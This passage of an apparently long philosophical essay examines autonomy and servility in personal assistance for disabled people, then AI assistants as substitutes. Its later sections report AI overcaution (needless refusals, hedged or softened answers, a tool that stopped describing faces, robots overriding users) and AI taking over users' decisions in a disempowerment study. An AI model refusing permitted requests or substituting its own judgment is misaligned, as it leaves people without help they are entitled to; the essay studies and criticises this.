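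This is uncomfortable for the movement, because an assistant who cared only about her employer's interests would be treating him like the toddler. Calling him the expert on his own life isn't enough to avoid this. The Norwegian assistant with the pyramid said something like this when she explained that her employer knew more than she did about his life and the help he needed. But Tom could believe that steak is bad for him and still want it, and if Ana were deferring to his expertise, she would have to serve him purée.

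A better reply is that Tom's wishes matter to Ana because it is his dinner. We give weight to a neighbour's wishes about her garden even if she is a terrible gardener, and this doesn't put us under her rule, because we would ignore her orders about ours. The Deferential Wife makes no such distinction, and lets her husband's wishes settle what she wears and where she lives.

Garnett's title comes from a comparison with writing a novel to someone else's plot. He describes a man who dreams of being an architect but takes over the family farm because his father wants him to. The son chose to obey, so he keeps some control, but he is living a life that his father plotted. When Ana cooks Tom's steak, she is helping with a page of his story. She gives up some control during her shift, as most people with jobs do, but Tom has no say in the plot of her life.

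The third premise, that the deference has limits, is often true but depends on the household. *The Abnegated Self* distinguishes both deference and giving up agency within limits set by an institution from transferring one's agency to someone else altogether. A job can set such limits, but an assistant who begins by cooking her employer's food his way may later let him choose her haircut, and after some years ask him whether to marry her boyfriend. She can reasonably ask for his advice, but if she would refuse to marry her boyfriend merely because her employer disliked him, her employer is making a decision that should be hers.

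Pay and the freedom to leave vary even more. Guldvik and colleagues report that in 2010 Norwegian users had an average of 33 hours of help a week and about three assistants each, or roughly eleven hours per assistant. That suits a student, who can leave without much trouble, but makes it hard to earn a full wage, especially since two-thirds of the assistants in an earlier survey had agreed to varying hours. Guldvik and colleagues also note that the experience does little to help an assistant get a better job.

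An assistant who can't find any other work may lack autonomy, however well she explains herself. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar, discussing Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy, gives the example of women who can become only nuns or wives, and so have too few options to be autonomous. The chapter *Answerability* makes a related objection to Westlund, arguing that being able to answer for what one does may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on one's circumstances.

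But she need not be servile. She may resent every insult and keep quiet because she has rent to pay. Her problem is external, as Garnett says of someone who hands her purse to a mugger. She needs better pay, a notice period and other employers to choose from, and it would be insulting to tell her to respect herself more. So the fourth premise can be false while the conclusion is still true, though the job may then be very unfair.

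On the fifth premise, most assistants who work eleven hours a week clearly have a life elsewhere, but one who lives with her employer and gets two days off a month may not have much of one. Her views are harder to check, since some employers want a silent assistant, and someone who says nothing at work may argue with her friends all evening. It is more worrying if she stops having opinions. Garnett notes that deference can be hidden, even from the person who defers. She can give good reasons for everything the other person wants even though she is actually moved by his wishes.

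The argument works for an assistant who defers because it is her employer's life. Nobody can tell from the job description whether a particular assistant defers for that reason.

### Freedom at someone else's expense

In *Care parading as service*, Neumann and Gundersen object to the ideal of the assistant as "hands and feet", regardless of how a particular assistant sees herself. They compare this ideal to Hegel's account of the lord and bondsman, in which the bondsman exists for the lord and his actions are really the lord's. They see this pattern when guests praise an employer for a meal the assistant cooked.

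Simone de Beauvoir used Hegel's idea to explain how men treat women as "the other" instead of as people with a point of view. Neumann and Gundersen think the metaphor does something similar to assistants, because in it the assistant is the limbs and the employer is the head. They add that metaphors guide behaviour, so an employer who talks this way may come to treat an assistant as if she had no mind. They conclude that under this ideal disabled people "can only be liberated at the expense of someone else".

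Gender makes the objection stronger. According to Guldvik and colleagues, 85 percent of Norwegian assistants are women. A badly paid job in which women are expected to go unnoticed in someone else's home looks a lot like old-fashioned domestic service, even if the employer is also a woman.

The argument about credit is less convincing. A minister gets the applause for a speech someone else wrote, and people who say they built a house usually hired builders to do it. This needn't degrade the speechwriter or the builders if others recognise them in more important ways. An assistant can let her employer take the compliments for the curry if he thanks her, pays her on time and listens when she says her back hurts.

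Low pay and unpredictable hours are more serious drawbacks. But, as Bagenstos argues about pay, much of the problem comes from how governments fund assistance, not from the employer's freedom to run her own life.

On a common reading of Hegel's story, the lord wants recognition but can get it only from a bondsman he doesn't regard as an equal, so it is worth little to him. A disabled employer who wants people to respect him as an adult in charge of his life has the same reason to prefer an assistant who could disagree with him.

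Neumann and Gundersen admit that the assistants mostly didn't share their worry. Lee argues that it is disrespectful to declare that someone lacks autonomy without first asking for her side. One of Lee's examples is sex workers who resent the assumption that they can't have chosen their work freely. An assistant might well resent a researcher comparing her to a bondsman, and it would be odd for the researcher to defend her as a thinking person while ignoring her opinion.

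However, the Deferential Wife is happy too, so the assistants' contentment doesn't show whether they are servile. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask what they think their employers owe them and what they would refuse to do.

### Four assistants

Paula left school at fifteen and works for a retired judge who is paralysed. She believes that people like him matter more than people like her. When he calls her stupid in front of guests, she thinks he has a right to. He dislikes her best friend, so she has stopped seeing her. When her brother asks why she puts up with all this, she tells him to ask the judge. Paula is clearly servile, because she doesn't know she is the judge's equal, runs her own life by his wishes, and doesn't take responsibility for how she lives.

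Irene has worked for the same woman for eleven years. She won't stand for rudeness and once insisted on an apology. But she now votes the way her employer does, and she turned down a flat because her employer disliked the street. She gave her sister sensible reasons for turning it down. When her employer changed her mind about the street a month later, Irene had equally sensible reasons for living there. Irene is probably servile to some degree, because she insists on politeness but doesn't much value her right to run her own life. If she sometimes rejected her employer's advice, she would just be someone with a trusted friend.

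Milena's employer cuts her breaks short and sends her to clean his brother's flat. She knows both are wrong and complains to her husband about them every night. At work she says nothing, because she can't find another job that lets her collect her children from school. Her employer is exploiting her, but she isn't servile. If this goes on for years, she may get so used to keeping quiet that she begins to think she has nothing to complain about.

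Owen may well defer more at work than Irene does, but he isn't servile. From eight until four he does what his employer tells him. He irons her shirts in an order he finds silly, and he sits behind her in meetings without speaking because, he says, they are her meetings. Most of her colleagues don't know his surname. But on the way home he tells her that her talk was too long. He claims his overtime, has refused to help her son move house on a Sunday, and plays the trombone in a band she can't stand.

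Since visible obedience is such a poor guide, it is better to ask:

- Does the assistant follow instructions because it is the employer's life, or because she thinks her own life counts for less?
- Can she name something that her employer has no right to tell her to do?
- If her employer wrongs her, does she recognise it as a wrong, whether or not she complains?
- When someone questions her own conduct, does she answer for herself?
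- Does she ever reach a conclusion that her employer would dislike?
- Does she make her own decisions about her friends, money and free time?

One bad answer is a reason to look more closely, and several are strong evidence of servility. If an assistant isn't good at explaining herself, what she does is better evidence than what she says. Whether she could afford to leave is also relevant, but being unable to afford it shows that she is vulnerable, not servile.

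Employers can use the same questions to check on themselves. An employer whose assistant has agreed with everything he has said for three years might wonder whether she feels free to disagree.

### Silence and advice

An assistant can respect his employer's authority to decide and still tell her what he thinks, as Owen did about the talk. Advice gives her a reason that she can consider and reject, so the decision is still hers. An assistant who never disagrees may even be slightly disrespectful, if he stays quiet because he thinks his employer couldn't cope with another view.

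An assistant can also fail her employer by staying silent. Suppose a man is about to leave for a job interview with soup on his tie, and his assistant says nothing because she sees herself as only his hands and feet. He would have wanted to know, and telling him still leaves him free to wear the tie.

Many disabled people have good reason to be tired of advice, because professionals and strangers have given it to them all their lives. An assistant's opinion is also harder to ignore than a friend's. If an assistant stops halfway through helping a man into his jacket to say that the blue one looks better, he may give in just to get dressed. She should keep helping him into the jacket while she says it, so that he doesn't have to persuade her first.

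An employer nearly always welcomes facts he may have missed, such as a stain or the time. Opinions about his weight or his girlfriend can usually wait until he asks. He can also make a rule about what his assistant comments on. Roger, who wanted his assistant to have no say in whether he went to work, could tell her not to comment when he stays at home. She should respect that, but she could still mention that his boss has phoned.

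Such a rule can cover only the employer's own affairs. He may tell his assistant not to comment on his clothes, but he may not forbid her to complain about her hours, because her hours are part of her life too.

An employer who wants honest advice will probably have to ask for it more than once, since the assistant could lose her job over the answer. It helps to ask in private, perhaps in the car after a meeting, and to take the advice now and then.

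## Using an AI assistant in place of a human helper

A blind man who wonders if there is soup on his tie can now point his phone at it and ask an app. He doesn't need an assistant in the room or owe anyone thanks, though a human assistant might have noticed the soup before he thought to ask.

Much of the research on using AI in place of a human helper covers blind people. For *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans between November 2024 and January 2025. The participants used apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI, which describe what a phone's camera sees, to sort post, read bank statements and tell a new debit card from an old one. They had previously asked mostly relatives, volunteers on video calls, or Aira, a company whose employees describe things remotely under confidentiality agreements.

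For *The AI Quagmire* (2026), Silverman, Whistler and colleagues surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users in the United States from July to October 2025. Among the disabled participants, 44 percent used AI to describe images, compared with 26 percent of the nondisabled participants. Both groups used AI about equally at work. The survey is weak evidence about people who employ personal assistants, because most participants had a university degree and only 159 had a physical disability and nine an intellectual disability.

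### Carrying out decisions and helping to make them

An AI can carry out a person's decision, which adds to their executional autonomy, or help them decide. The requests in this table are typical of those in the studies.

| Request | What the AI does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read out this bank statement | Carries out a decision | What to do about the overdraft |
| Make a table in Word | Carries out a decision | What goes in the table |
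| Turn off the lights and play my audiobook | Carries out a decision | When, and which book |
| Make this email sound professional | Carries out a decision, but picks the words | Whether to send it |
| Is there anything embarrassing behind me in this photo? | Supplies a fact for a decision | Whether to post the photo |
| Break this assignment into small steps | Helps to make a decision | Which steps to follow |
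| Which keywords would an employer look for? | Helps to make a decision | Which of them to use |

Siân, who has limited dexterity, used to need about 45 minutes to make a simple table in Word. She now does it with one spoken instruction, according to the Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust*, and still decides what goes in it.

Writing is less clear-cut. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 people who had a wide range of disabilities, 17 of whom used generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. One participant, Lex, got into trouble with a professor over the tone of an email. Lex now writes messages as they come to mind and has ChatGPT make them sound professional. Lex decides what to say but gives the software a lot of discretion over how to say it.

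That discretion can introduce errors. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers between June and September 2024 for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*. One of them tried LinkedIn's profile-writing tool, which kept listing programming languages she didn't know. If she hadn't checked the text, employers would have read claims under her name that she never made. This is a milder version of the problem with facilitated communication, and much easier to fix, because she could read the draft and delete the mistakes.

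Several of the job seekers used AI mainly because they thought employers did. One asked ChatGPT which keywords a screening program might look for. The job seekers couldn't know whether a program had rejected them or whether the keywords helped. Another avoided AI altogether because she wanted a person to read her application and feared that a program would discard everyone who doesn't drive. Many relied on blind friends for advice about these systems, and one found their advice more useful than the careers office.

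Automated hiring can create a need for human help. One blind person in the survey had to close her screen reader, the software that reads the screen aloud, to take a company's speaking test, so she hired a friend to click the buttons.

### Bodily tasks and robots

A chatbot can't lift a person out of bed, wash or dress them, cut up their food or clear a breathing tube, and these are the tasks many people need an assistant for. One physically disabled participant in the survey had to film their face from several angles for a job application. They couldn't hold the phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver had to help. Similarly, self-driving cars replace the driver, but a power wheelchair user pointed out that most aren't designed for getting a wheelchair in and out without help.

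Robots can do some physical work. An arm attached to a wheelchair can pick up a cup, and a feeding device can raise a spoon to someone's mouth, though a person usually has to set it up and fill the bowl. Research on robots for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities has mostly had other aims. *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent review in which the vast majority of studies of AI-equipped robots were about teaching social skills to autistic children. It also cites a study in which robots that gave reminders helped people keep to their routines. A reminder can help someone who forgets to take a bath, but Tom needs physical help getting in and out of the tub.

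### Privacy, timing and gratitude

One of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed sometimes uses an app to read tax papers at night, because she doesn't want to wake her family and wouldn't show the papers to a volunteer. She trusts the app less than her family but more than a stranger. Another participant used AI to make sense of her mammogram report. Before, she would have asked her sister to ask her brother-in-law.

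An AI also doesn't get tired of questions. A disabled student in the survey valued a tutor that never got impatient or thought they were stupid. Kim, in the focus groups, appreciated help from people but said it made her "feel more disabled". Ethan, who is deafblind, has to train people just to be with him, because they can get nervous about things they don't understand. The movement wanted disabled people to pay for help so that they wouldn't have to be grateful for it. Someone who uses an AI has no helper to be grateful to and no rota to arrange.

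But AI needs training too. Nicole, who is blind, sent ChatGPT a picture of a form and asked which items she had selected. It told her they were the ones with red check marks. "Hey, genius, you're talking to a blind person," she replied. She has to keep reminding it, whereas most human assistants would remember after the first time. Other participants repeatedly reworded their requests or paid for a better version. Amy, who wasn't getting paid for her work, found the free version's limits hard to live with but couldn't easily afford the paid version.

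Privacy also depends on what happens to the images. Silverman and colleagues asked people who used AI descriptions whether they would rather have an AI or a human read their sensitive documents. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60 percent of blind and low-vision users preferred the AI. If it shared them with a technology company, only 16 percent did. Most people therefore seem to want privacy from both human helpers and technology companies, which many current tools can't guarantee.

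### Errors the user cannot check

One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study used an app to read a pregnancy test. The app gave a positive result several times, then a negative one after the participant took more pictures, and the participant was relieved. The researchers present this as a case of someone keeping a personal matter private. It is, but nothing in the story shows that the negative result was right. A friend who could see the test would have been more useful, though the participant would have had less privacy.

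In the survey, 91 disabled users of image descriptions (about 19 percent, going by the survey's percentages) and 15 nondisabled users (about 9 percent) reported mistakes that had hurt them or made their lives harder. Disabled people may use the descriptions more, and for more important things. They were nevertheless more likely than nondisabled users to rate the descriptions as mostly accurate (56 percent against 46 percent), but less likely to rate captions that way. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled users can spot a bad caption more easily than a bad description. This is plausible, since a wrong caption often makes no sense in the conversation, while a wrong description can sound reasonable.

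Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people who used AI for small matters and asked a person about money, medicine or finding their way. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because it isn't always clear beforehand which matters are small. When a survey participant asked an app for the directions on a tube of ointment, it read out an instruction to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was obvious, but if the app had read "twice a day" where the tube said "once", the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

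Dey and colleagues add that a relative who misreads a label can admit being unsure or look again, and is answerable for the mistake. A blind user can also ask an AI to look again, but may get the same error in the same confident tone. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes generative AI as one source of help alongside other apps and people.

AI has improved a great deal since most of these interviews, so such mistakes are probably rarer now. But people check a tool less when it is nearly always right, and the mistakes that remain may be the plausible ones. A user can occasionally test an app on something a friend has already read to them, much as a family can test whether a helper is really conveying someone's words.

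### Surveillance and company

One man avoids running photographs from expensive restaurants through AI, even when he is there for a friend's birthday, because he is afraid of losing his disability benefits. Sharma and colleagues don't report anyone losing benefits this way, but his fear already limits what he can use AI for. A sighted person can look at the same photograph without leaving a record.

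Technology is also used to monitor human helpers. In a talk that the database Terra Firma lists as *Against Technoableist AI*, the philosopher Ashley Shew discusses state programmes that electronically verify personal attendants' visits. She also discusses a bionic-eye company that failed and left its users without sight. Switching chatbots is much easier than replacing an implant, but even a small change can be serious. One survey participant's voice assistant and screen reader worked differently after an update, during an emergency.

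People disagree about whether AI can provide company. Kim speaks Spanish with ChatGPT and feels as if she has someone to talk to. Some of the people Dey and colleagues interviewed thought that taking routine requests away from relatives left more room for the requests that needed a person. That may be true for someone with plenty of visitors, but a person whose only visitor comes to read the post could lose that visitor to an app that reads it. Among survey participants who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43 percent found the AI less helpful and 29 percent found it more helpful. One participant complained to a chatbot about her health, and it replied with a question about the "death positivity movement".

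### What parents hope for

Tyshka and colleagues interviewed 16 parents, from 13 families, whose adult children with intellectual disabilities were preparing to live more independently. They did not interview the adult children.

The parents described help in three stages: getting a task started, assisting with it and checking the result. They could imagine technology doing parts of this. One mother wanted a voice to talk her son through making oatmeal. Another parent's daughter already asks Alexa about the weather before choosing the next day's clothes. Simpler solutions also worked. One man does his own laundry because his parent put marks on the machine.

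The parents worried most that their knowledge would be lost. New support staff took six months to find out that a man called Harry was left-handed, although his parent had told them at the start. That parent hoped AI could keep such information in one place for every new worker.

This would be very useful, but a parent's knowledge has gaps. One parent didn't know her son could cook a pizza until he did it. An AI that had learned from her a week earlier might have told every new assistant to keep him away from the oven. Other parents wanted monitoring, such as a floor sensor to show when a son was out of bed. Their wish is understandable, since one man secretly stopped taking his medicine, with dangerous results. But the son would have to live with the sensor, so somebody should ask him before installing it.

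### Interdependence, sovereignty and independent living

Designers of assistive technology have traditionally counted it a success when someone can do a task alone. The independent-living movement never used "independence" in that sense, though its European network, ENIL, comes close in *Artificial intelligence and independent living*, a short study based on 16 survey replies and a discussion with ten disabled people in early 2024. The study describes AI's potential for "reducing human intermediaries". That helps people who want fewer intermediaries, but Ratzka would hardly have wanted to give up a good assistant and struggle with an app instead.

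In 2018 Bennett, Brady and Branham, in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, proposed adding interdependence to the field's aims, as a complement to independence. Their framework has four parts:

- look at the relations between people, technologies and surroundings, not just at what one person can do;
- notice that people give and receive several kinds of help at once;
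- recognise the work disabled people do to create access, including for others;
- question rankings that value some abilities above others.

Thomas, from the focus groups, is blind and has lost some of his hearing. He uses ChatGPT to read documents aloud and to translate them for his mother, who speaks Spanish. A designer who measured only whether he could read a letter alone would miss that he also uses ChatGPT to help his mother.

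The framework makes such help visible but doesn't settle when a person should use a machine and when another person. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) try to address this in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*. They analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives, published between 2011 and 2025, and found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things alone. They propose aiming instead for "relational sovereignty", a disabled person's authority to decide when to be independent or interdependent, and on what terms. Designers would then ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?"

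They classify experiences along two scales. One runs from independence to interdependence, and the other measures how far others recognise the person's authority. Here is how this might apply to a blind woman's post:

| | She sets the terms | Someone else sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **No other person helps** | She uses an app because she likes her privacy | The council stops paying for a reader and gives her an app |
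| **Another person helps** | Her assistant reads the post to her over breakfast | A home-care worker opens it whenever he has time |

In the right-hand column she is dependent in both cases, even though in one she reads her post without help. This is the most useful part of the proposal. The proposal is less of a departure than its title suggests, because Ratzka had defined independence as control long before. It also works more smoothly for machines than for people, since a human assistant, unlike an app, may have terms of their own, such as time for breakfast.

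*AI and disabled people's independent living* (2025) starts from the right to independent living in the UN disability convention. Drawing on a review of recent literature, it lists three ways AI could support that right. AI could make technological help ordinary for everyone, make it more acceptable for people and machines to work as one, and show how much everybody relies on others. The three corresponding dangers are placing too much value on self-sufficiency, unjust algorithms, and "techno-fetishism", or treating technology as a solution in itself. This checklist doesn't measure how often these benefits and dangers occur, but it does identify a real conflict between them. A reading app, for example, could make needing help seem ordinary, but it could also make needing a person's help seem like a failure.

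### Whether AI could replace paid hours

None of these studies was designed to measure whether funders had cut anyone's hours of human help because of AI, so they don't show whether this is happening. In the survey, 28 percent of disabled and 11 percent of nondisabled participants reported a healthcare denial in the past two years. Nearly half of the disabled participants with a denial suspected that AI was involved, but they had no way to check, and these denials were mostly refusals to pay for medicines and procedures.

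An example from the focus groups suggests how this could happen. Amy, who is deaf, used AI to transcribe her classes because her school provided no transcription. The software may have saved her from retaking a course, but it also meant that the school faced no consequences for failing to provide transcription.

Funders have an obvious motive. Suppose a woman gets 30 hours of assistance a week at $18 an hour, and her assistants spend three of those hours on post, forms and emails. If AI takes over this work and the scheme removes the hours, it saves:

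3 hours × 52 weeks × $18 = $2,808 a year

She may still need those three hours of assistance, though. Her assistant probably reads the post while waiting to help her to the toilet, and she will need that help just as often when an app does the reading. Even if the app does free up the three hours, she might prefer to keep them for going to the cinema. An assessor who wants to know whether AI has reduced her need for help should look at when she needs physical help from a person, and ask which other tasks she would still rather do with somebody there.

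## Deciding when an AI assistant should follow, question or refuse

An app that reads a blind woman's post can also refuse to tell her what is in an envelope. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, met a similar refusal in 2023 while testing a Be My Eyes tool that ran on an OpenAI model. According to The New York Times, the tool stopped describing people's faces one day, citing privacy. Mosen was disappointed because he thought he should get the same information as a sighted person.

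OpenAI worried that the tool could identify strangers from photographs, which some privacy laws restrict. That is a reason to protect strangers, but it doesn't justify hiding from Mosen whether his own friend is smiling, which everybody else in the room can see.

### Refusing for the user's own good

Other refusals aim to protect the user. The case against them extends the movement's argument about human helpers:

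1. A disabled adult may make her own decisions about her own life, including risky ones.
2. A helper who withholds help or information for her own good puts his decision in place of hers.
3. The effect on her is the same whether the helper is a person or a program.
4. So an AI that refuses, lectures or softens its answer for her own good repeats the caregiver's error.

Suppose a man with a spinal injury asks a chatbot how to have sex with a catheter in place. If it tells him to see a doctor, he at least knows it hasn't answered. If it begins with three paragraphs about intimacy taking many forms, he has to get through them to reach the answer, which takes a while with a screen reader. Softening an answer can be worse, because the user may not notice it. If a blind woman asks how she looks in a photo and the chatbot says only that she looks lovely, she won't find out that she has toothpaste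 on her chin.

The same refusal can also harm a disabled person more. If an app won't describe a rash, a sighted man can look at it himself, but a blind man has to find somebody to show it to, which may be what he wanted to avoid.

Researchers measure unnecessary refusals with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 of them for *XSTest* (2023). Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused more than a third, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to today's refusal rates. A model that rarely refuses overall could still often refuse the questions disabled people need to ask about their bodies. Counting refusals also misses the ways an assistant can fail someone without refusing.

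### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the document's central "chain of command". Instructions can come from OpenAI, from a developer who builds a product on the model, or from the user. When they conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid helping to cause catastrophic or physical harm or to break the law. Most other guidance sets defaults that users can change.

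In the February version, OpenAI (2025) put as much guidance as possible at the weakest level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Farrell, who complained about agency staff reporting disabled smokers, would presumably agree with that rule.

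OpenAI also doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality for everybody. This is a good reason for restraint, though the hard rules also involve moral judgments. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that empowering the user and preventing harm can conflict directly, such as when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

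On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social norms and doing reliable work. Some of this resembles Kittay's view of care, but OpenAI doesn't ask for the emotional bond she wants.

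The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage from the spec about a user who might later regret an angry email. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out what the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made".

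That is close to what Ana did with Tom's steak when she raised the risk, suggested a safer way and then cooked it. It is stricter than the UN committee's "best interpretation", which lets others act on what they think someone would want when they can't find out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters here because almost everyone agrees about an angry email, but many people would disagree about the steak.

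Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more explicit about people who take risks with their own lives. If a legal activity would endanger only the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also warns that unhelpful answers are not automatically safe.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in September 2026, is mainly about keeping AI under control. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. OpenAI and Anthropic also want their models to support human oversight.

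Human control in this sense differs from the control that Ratzka wanted, which was disabled people's control over their own help. A model could be under human control, obeying its developer perfectly and shutting down on request, and still refuse to describe a blind man's rash to him.

### How an AI's position differs from a human assistant's

When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions. The table compares Ana, who works for Tom, with a general-purpose AI assistant.

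| | Ana | An AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of Tom | She has spent years of mornings with him | It has what he types or shows it, and perhaps a stored memory |
| Who is asking | She can see him | It often can't tell him from his nephew |
| Number of users | One or a few | Up to hundreds of millions |
| Harm to others | She sees him ask for the driver's seat after four glasses of wine | It may see only the question |
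| Other bosses | Perhaps an agency or a council | The developer, and often another company that built the app |
| Dismissal | Tom can dismiss her but needs a replacement | He can switch in minutes but can't change the company's rules |

The first two differences give an AI more reason to ask questions. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, his intentions, or the safeguards around him. If Tom asks a chatbot how to prepare steak for someone who has trouble swallowing, it doesn't know whether Ana will be at the table, and it can't help him if he chokes. It can answer and also ask whether someone who knows what to do will be there. Ignorance is a weaker reason to refuse, since Tom can supply the missing facts. But if the AI disbelieves him whenever he does, it treats him the same way as the professionals who thought they knew better.

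The number of users changes the problem more, because Ana decides what to do for one man, while a developer's rule applies to everybody who sends a similar request. To take invented numbers, suppose a million people ask which painkillers are dangerous with alcohol, and one in 10,000 wants to hurt himself. Answering gives the information to 100 people at risk. Refusing withholds it from the other 999,900, and if one in a thousand of those then takes a dangerous combination by mistake, about 1,000 people are in danger. So refusing everybody could easily do more harm than answering.

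The calculation is different for step-by-step instructions for suicide, because few people have any other use for them. A rule against giving them is reasonable, and Ana wouldn't give them either. But a rule designed for the average user can fail disabled people. For example, someone who takes a high dose of a muscle relaxant on prescription may ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else. OpenAI's new guidance on considering context should help, if that person is willing to let a company store their medical history.

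Both human and AI assistants should refuse to help harm other people, for the same reason Ana wouldn't help Tom drive drunk. An AI has less chance to see such harm coming, but it can do more harm if it has access to email, bank accounts and door locks.

A commercial chatbot is closer to an agency's home-care worker than to a personal assistant, because the user gives it tasks within limits that someone else has set. In March 2026, OpenAI listed maintaining its own "license to operate" as one of three goals for the Model Spec. A company that fears lawsuits has the same motive for caution as the boss who won't let anyone cross the road. OpenAI does promise not to train its models to increase revenue, or to keep people online when that doesn't benefit them.

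AI assistants are easy to dismiss, which partly makes up for this. A user can stop using an app without a notice period or a tribunal, and if she dislikes one company's rules, she can try another. But switching doesn't help her if every app that describes photographs refuses to describe faces. Ratzka accepted that people could buy assistance from a company if they chose how much control to take on. AI companies could better meet that condition by letting an adult turn off warnings about her own risks once, instead of making her argue each time.

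### When the assistant takes over

An AI that never refuses can still fail its user by making her decisions for her. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest, so people didn't have to read them. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

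The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. The researchers could seldom see a user's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential was high, for example, when the AI confirmed a delusion, or when a user asked it to settle every moral question or make many of her decisions.

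The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI could badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to someone they were dating, and the AI gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent messages the AI had drafted regretted it at once, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me." Signs of this kind of harm appeared in 0.018 percent of the conversations studied, but people who regret a message don't always come back to report it.

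Lex also sends emails that ChatGPT worded, but some people in the study asked the AI to "think instead of me". In terms of Collopy's distinction, Lex mostly delegates carrying out decisions, while they delegate the decisions themselves. They may have done so freely, like the bored host who asked for "something nice for five". Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one if it leads a person away from her own values.

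Their measure of reliance fits disabled people less well. The most severe level describes a user who cannot function without AI, and one example is someone who says, "I can't get through my day without you." Ed Roberts could have said the same to his attendants. The researchers treat reliance only as a possible risk factor for disempowerment, and say that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone, as when people navigate by GPS instead of the stars. But a company that used such ratings to decide when its AI should do less might withdraw help from the people who need it most. Asking an AI whether to shower or eat first, for example, may be a good way for someone with a brain injury to get both done.

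In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share was well below average where users had come to regret an action. Training models on immediate approval could therefore teach them to disempower users. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

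Their test of the preference model is also biased. When a user asks the AI for a value judgment, the grader can count a direct answer as disempowering and a refusal as safe. But a woman who asks whether her speech is too harsh on her brother may just want an opinion, as Owen's employer did about her talk. If the AI asks what her values are instead, she may find it as irritating as the Norwegian helpers who hovered. The grader also sometimes marked identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best". A better test would check whether the user got a reason she could reject, and whether she made the decision.

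The researchers put immediate safety before empowerment only when someone is in an acute crisis. The movement could agree about a suicidal person who has stopped thinking clearly. But "vulnerable" covers many more people than that (about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability), and grief or poverty doesn't make a person unable to decide.

### Robots that help against the user's wishes

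A robot can interfere more directly than a chatbot. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes María, who lives alone after a stroke that affected her memory, sight and balance. She refuses a nurse and won't move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it.

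Ghosh and colleagues call it "robot-mediated paternalism" when a robot does something meant to benefit a user who doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. The problem may be the aim or only the method. In an example adapted from theirs, a woman might want to eat better and welcome a robot that suggests recipes, but object if it takes the biscuits out of her cupboard. They say "mediated" because a robot can't have a caregiver's intentions. The people who designed the robot, bought it or told it what to do decided to override her.

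A chatbot's refusal can be paternalistic even if the chatbot has no motives. A company that writes a rule to protect users from upsetting medical facts does have a motive, and the user gets the same non-answer whether the motive is the company's or the chatbot's.

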